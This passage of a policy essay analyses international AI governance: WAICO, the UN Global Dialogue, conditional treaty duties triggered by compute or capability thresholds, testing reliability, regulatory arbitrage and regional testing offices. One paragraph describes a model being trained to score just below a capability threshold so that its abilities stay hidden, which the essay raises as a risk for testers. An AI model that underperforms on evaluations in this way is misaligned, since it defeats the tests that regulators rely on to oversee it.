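
WAICO could still affect audits through its standards. If its members adopted a common test for chatbots, any auditor working in those countries would use it, whether or not WAICO employed inspectors. The Business Times article likewise argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority.

WAICO's members seem to care most about access to AI. At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to models and computing power, while other Iranian delegates proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government that worries more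 about missing out on AI than about losing control of it has a clear reason to join.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a wider membership and even less power. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with the scientific panel. All UN members can take part in its yearly meetings, which began in Geneva in July 2026. It has no mandate to cover military AI and can't require an audit or accept one. Its advantage is that the United States, China and countries with no AI industry can all attend without first agreeing on the risk. They could use it to settle modest questions that every other design depends on, such as what counts as a serious AI incident. A forum that tries to satisfy every government will usually produce vague language on anything more ambitious.

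### Duties that start at a threshold

Governments can sometimes make a deal because their forecasts differ. They can accept a conditional obligation now, meaning a duty that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model becoming able to break into a well-defended company without human help. The leaders' appeal includes a mild version, in which crossing a threshold would oblige governments only to meet.

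In this invented example, Arden's government thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will reach a certain threshold by 2028, while Brava's puts it at 5%. If AI reaches the threshold, each country must run its own $10 billion audit programme. Arden's expected cost is therefore $5 billion. Brava's is only $0.5 billion, so it might sign in return for a small concession.

Suppose Brava sees no benefit in the programmes, while Arden would gain $30 billion from both once AI crosses the threshold. Arden's expected gain is $15 billion. If it spent $0.6 billion on a concession to Brava, such as free use of its testing laboratories, Arden would still expect to come out $9.4 billion ahead, and Brava would expect to come out $0.1 billion ahead. If both programmes had to start today, they would cost $20 billion for certain. That is more than Arden expects to gain, so no concession could make both governments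 better off.

The offer also tests what Brava believes. If its government really thinks the chance is 5%, it should take the deal. If it refuses, it may privately expect AI to advance faster than it admits, or it may object to making promises to Arden on any terms.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Two of them work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to draw attention to the risk of human extinction. Under the treaty, a developer that used more than a set amount of computing power for training would need audits of its model, security and governance. A network of AI security institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This would give the institutes far more power than they have now.

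### What should the threshold measure?

The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's abilities, and regulators can estimate it before training ends. But experts disagree about where to set the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Most were below 10²⁵, the threshold for extra duties under EU law. One proposal would also ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵, only two and a half times the EU threshold.

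A limit on computing power also goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the calculations needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to cover equally capable models. Under one proposal in the review, governments would meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while two researchers recommend revising it every couple of months. Arden and Brava could reopen their disagreement about the risk at each revision.

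A capability threshold is closer to what governments care about, but somebody has to test models before AI reaches it. Brava would therefore have to accept some testing from the first day, even though it would sign because it expects to do nothing. Testing is cheap compared with a $10 billion programme, so this may not stop Brava from signing. But a conditional duty to audit works only alongside an unconditional duty to test models.

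The parties could then disagree about whether AI had crossed the line. METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, show how easily each government could find a score that suited it. The treaty would have to name the test and the scoring rule before anyone knew the results. It could also require three laboratories to run the test and accept the majority result. If each laboratory misses a real crossing 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, the majority misses about 10% and raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. This assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent, which they won't be if all three use the same flawed test.

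Governments would also have to decide whether to require proof that a model is dangerous or proof that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe both approaches. One researcher, Righetti, points out that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, it might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He would design tests that could convince policymakers that a danger was real, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to give positive evidence that their models are safe.

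A sceptical government will prefer Righetti's approach, and an alarmed one will prefer Miotti and Wasil's. They could compromise by using both. If a model passes a cheap test, that might trigger an investigation, but only a more realistic trial would trigger the expensive duty. This would delay the duty, because controlled trials can take months.

Companies may also design products to stay just below a threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia made slower versions that fell under the limits. An AI developer could train a model to score slightly below the threshold, or stop looking for further abilities once the model's score got close. Testers would need to search thoroughly for hidden abilities in any model that scores near the threshold.

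### Would a sceptical government keep its promise?

Once AI reaches the threshold, Brava owes the full $10 billion rather than an expected $0.5 billion, and it has already received the concession. It will be tempted to refuse unless breaking the promise would cost it more than $10 billion, for example through lost trade. In the invented example, Arden should still sign as long as it thinks Brava is at least about 37% likely to comply. Arden could make compliance more likely by requiring Brava to pass the necessary law first and by giving the concession in instalments.

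Making penalties automatic can get them past a veto, but it can't make a government enforce penalties it considers illegitimate. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if one of the governments in the agreement told the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Nobody could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China said the step had no legal force.

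Governments may also be too slow. During 18 months of negotiations, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, and about sixfold if it doubled every seven. Negotiators who began after AI reached the threshold would therefore be discussing systems that were no longer the most advanced.

The parties could reduce this problem by setting an earlier warning level at a quarter of the main threshold. When AI reached it, they would hire auditors and open laboratories but not yet start the full programme. This would give them eight months to prepare if task length doubled every four months, or 14 months if it doubled every seven. The FDA took more than five years to assess Europe's drug inspectorates, so Arden and Brava would probably have to start assessing each other's auditors well before any warning.

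### Where developers would go

Any arrangement with stricter rules in some countries than in others could lead developers to move to the more lenient ones. Shipping is the standard cautionary example. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, although most of the owners are based elsewhere. Some shipowners registered there partly because taxes were lower and rules were lighter.

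Shipping also offers a remedy, which is to inspect foreign ships in port, whatever flag they fly. European port authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign companies, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters to Corin. Moving is also hard because developers depend on large data centres and on staff who may not want to leave.

A developer can still stay out of a strict market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of uncertainty about the rules there. A developer could also train a model in a lenient country for its own research and never sell it. Rules on sales wouldn't cover that model, just as port inspections don't cover a ship that never docks.

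If the market with strict rules is large enough, most developers will comply, and some may apply those rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules are the EU's. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, which left them with less protection under the European law.

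For AI, the effect probably depends on how easily a company can make separate versions. If a company has tested for the EU whether a model will help with weapons, it has no reason to repeat the test for Brazil, and any change it makes to the model itself reaches customers everywhere. But it can switch a filter on in France and off in Brazil. So one large market could in practice set the standard for testing, while safeguards continued to vary. Other countries would benefit from the tests but have no say in what the testers looked for.

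### Rival blocs and open models

WAICO and the groups around the United States could develop into rival audit blocs, each of which accepts only its own members' results. An auditor in one bloc might then find a dangerous flaw and have no way to warn the other bloc. Duplicate audit fees would be a minor problem by comparison, since a company that sells in both blocs could easily afford to pay $1 million twice.

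The division isn't complete so far. Kazakhstan's president signed the leaders' appeal and has also praised WAICO, which his country helped found. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News, though he may have expected a refusal. China and the United States also have their own AI dialogue and an agreed channel for incidents. A country that belongs to several groups could pass test results between them if both sides trusted it.

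Openly released models would weaken any club, because people in Arden could download one from Corin without approval from Arden's auditors. WAICO plans to support open-source AI, and most governments aren't ready for it. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had relatively stable arrangements in the area covering open-source AI, data governance and supply chains.

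A club still has some influence over open models. Few businesses can run the largest ones on their own computers, so most rent computers from cloud companies, which Arden can regulate if they operate there. Arden can also forbid its banks and hospitals from using unaudited models. These measures would protect ordinary customers better than they would stop criminals, who can rent computers elsewhere.

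### Countries without auditors

Most countries can't audit a frontier developer and won't be able to soon. They often have to choose between accepting another country's verdict, whatever it leaves out, and having no audit.

Medicine regulation is a better model. Since 2001 the World Health Organization has assessed medicines for HIV, malaria and other diseases, partly for countries with small regulators. Under a later scheme, the WHO gives participating regulators its full assessment reports, and they aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve the medicine. A small regulator gets detailed evidence that it couldn't afford to produce and still makes its own decision.

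Governments could copy this for AI through a regional testing office. If ten countries equally split the cost of a $3 million-a-year office, each would pay $300,000 a year. The office could read foreign test records, run extra tests in local languages, and question developers on behalf of all ten. Developers would have more reason to answer ten countries than one. But the office would have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more, and it would depend on developers for access.

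The help that larger countries offer isn't neutral. The 22 leaders want every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and the World Internet Conference wants more countries to have usable testing tools and methods. But a country that got both its models and its testers from China, or both from the United States, would be relying on the seller's government to judge the product. It would be safer to get the model from one and the tests from the other, or to have a third country with no leading developer do the testing.

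### The case for different rules

Trager and colleagues warn that separate national rules will leave some countries with inadequate regulation and make cooperation harder. But there is also a good argument that differences are useful, because nobody knows yet which audits work, and auditors who share a method share its blind spots. If two auditors each miss 20% of dangerous models, 4% will get past both if their errors are independent, but 20% will if their blind spots are identical.

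Thalidomide shows why automatically accepting other countries' safety approvals can be dangerous. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957, and dozens of countries allowed it. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because she thought the evidence of safety was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few of them were American. If the FDA had automatically accepted European approvals, many more American babies would have been harmed.

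The example works well partly because thalidomide harmed people in the countries that sold it. Some AI harms are also mostly local. If a companion chatbot makes lonely users dependent, the damage falls mainly where the company offers it, so Brava and Corin could try different rules and compare the results after a few years. But a model that helps someone design a virus could harm people even in countries that had banned the model. Governments therefore have much less to gain from different rules on those models, and a stronger reason to agree on minimum rules.
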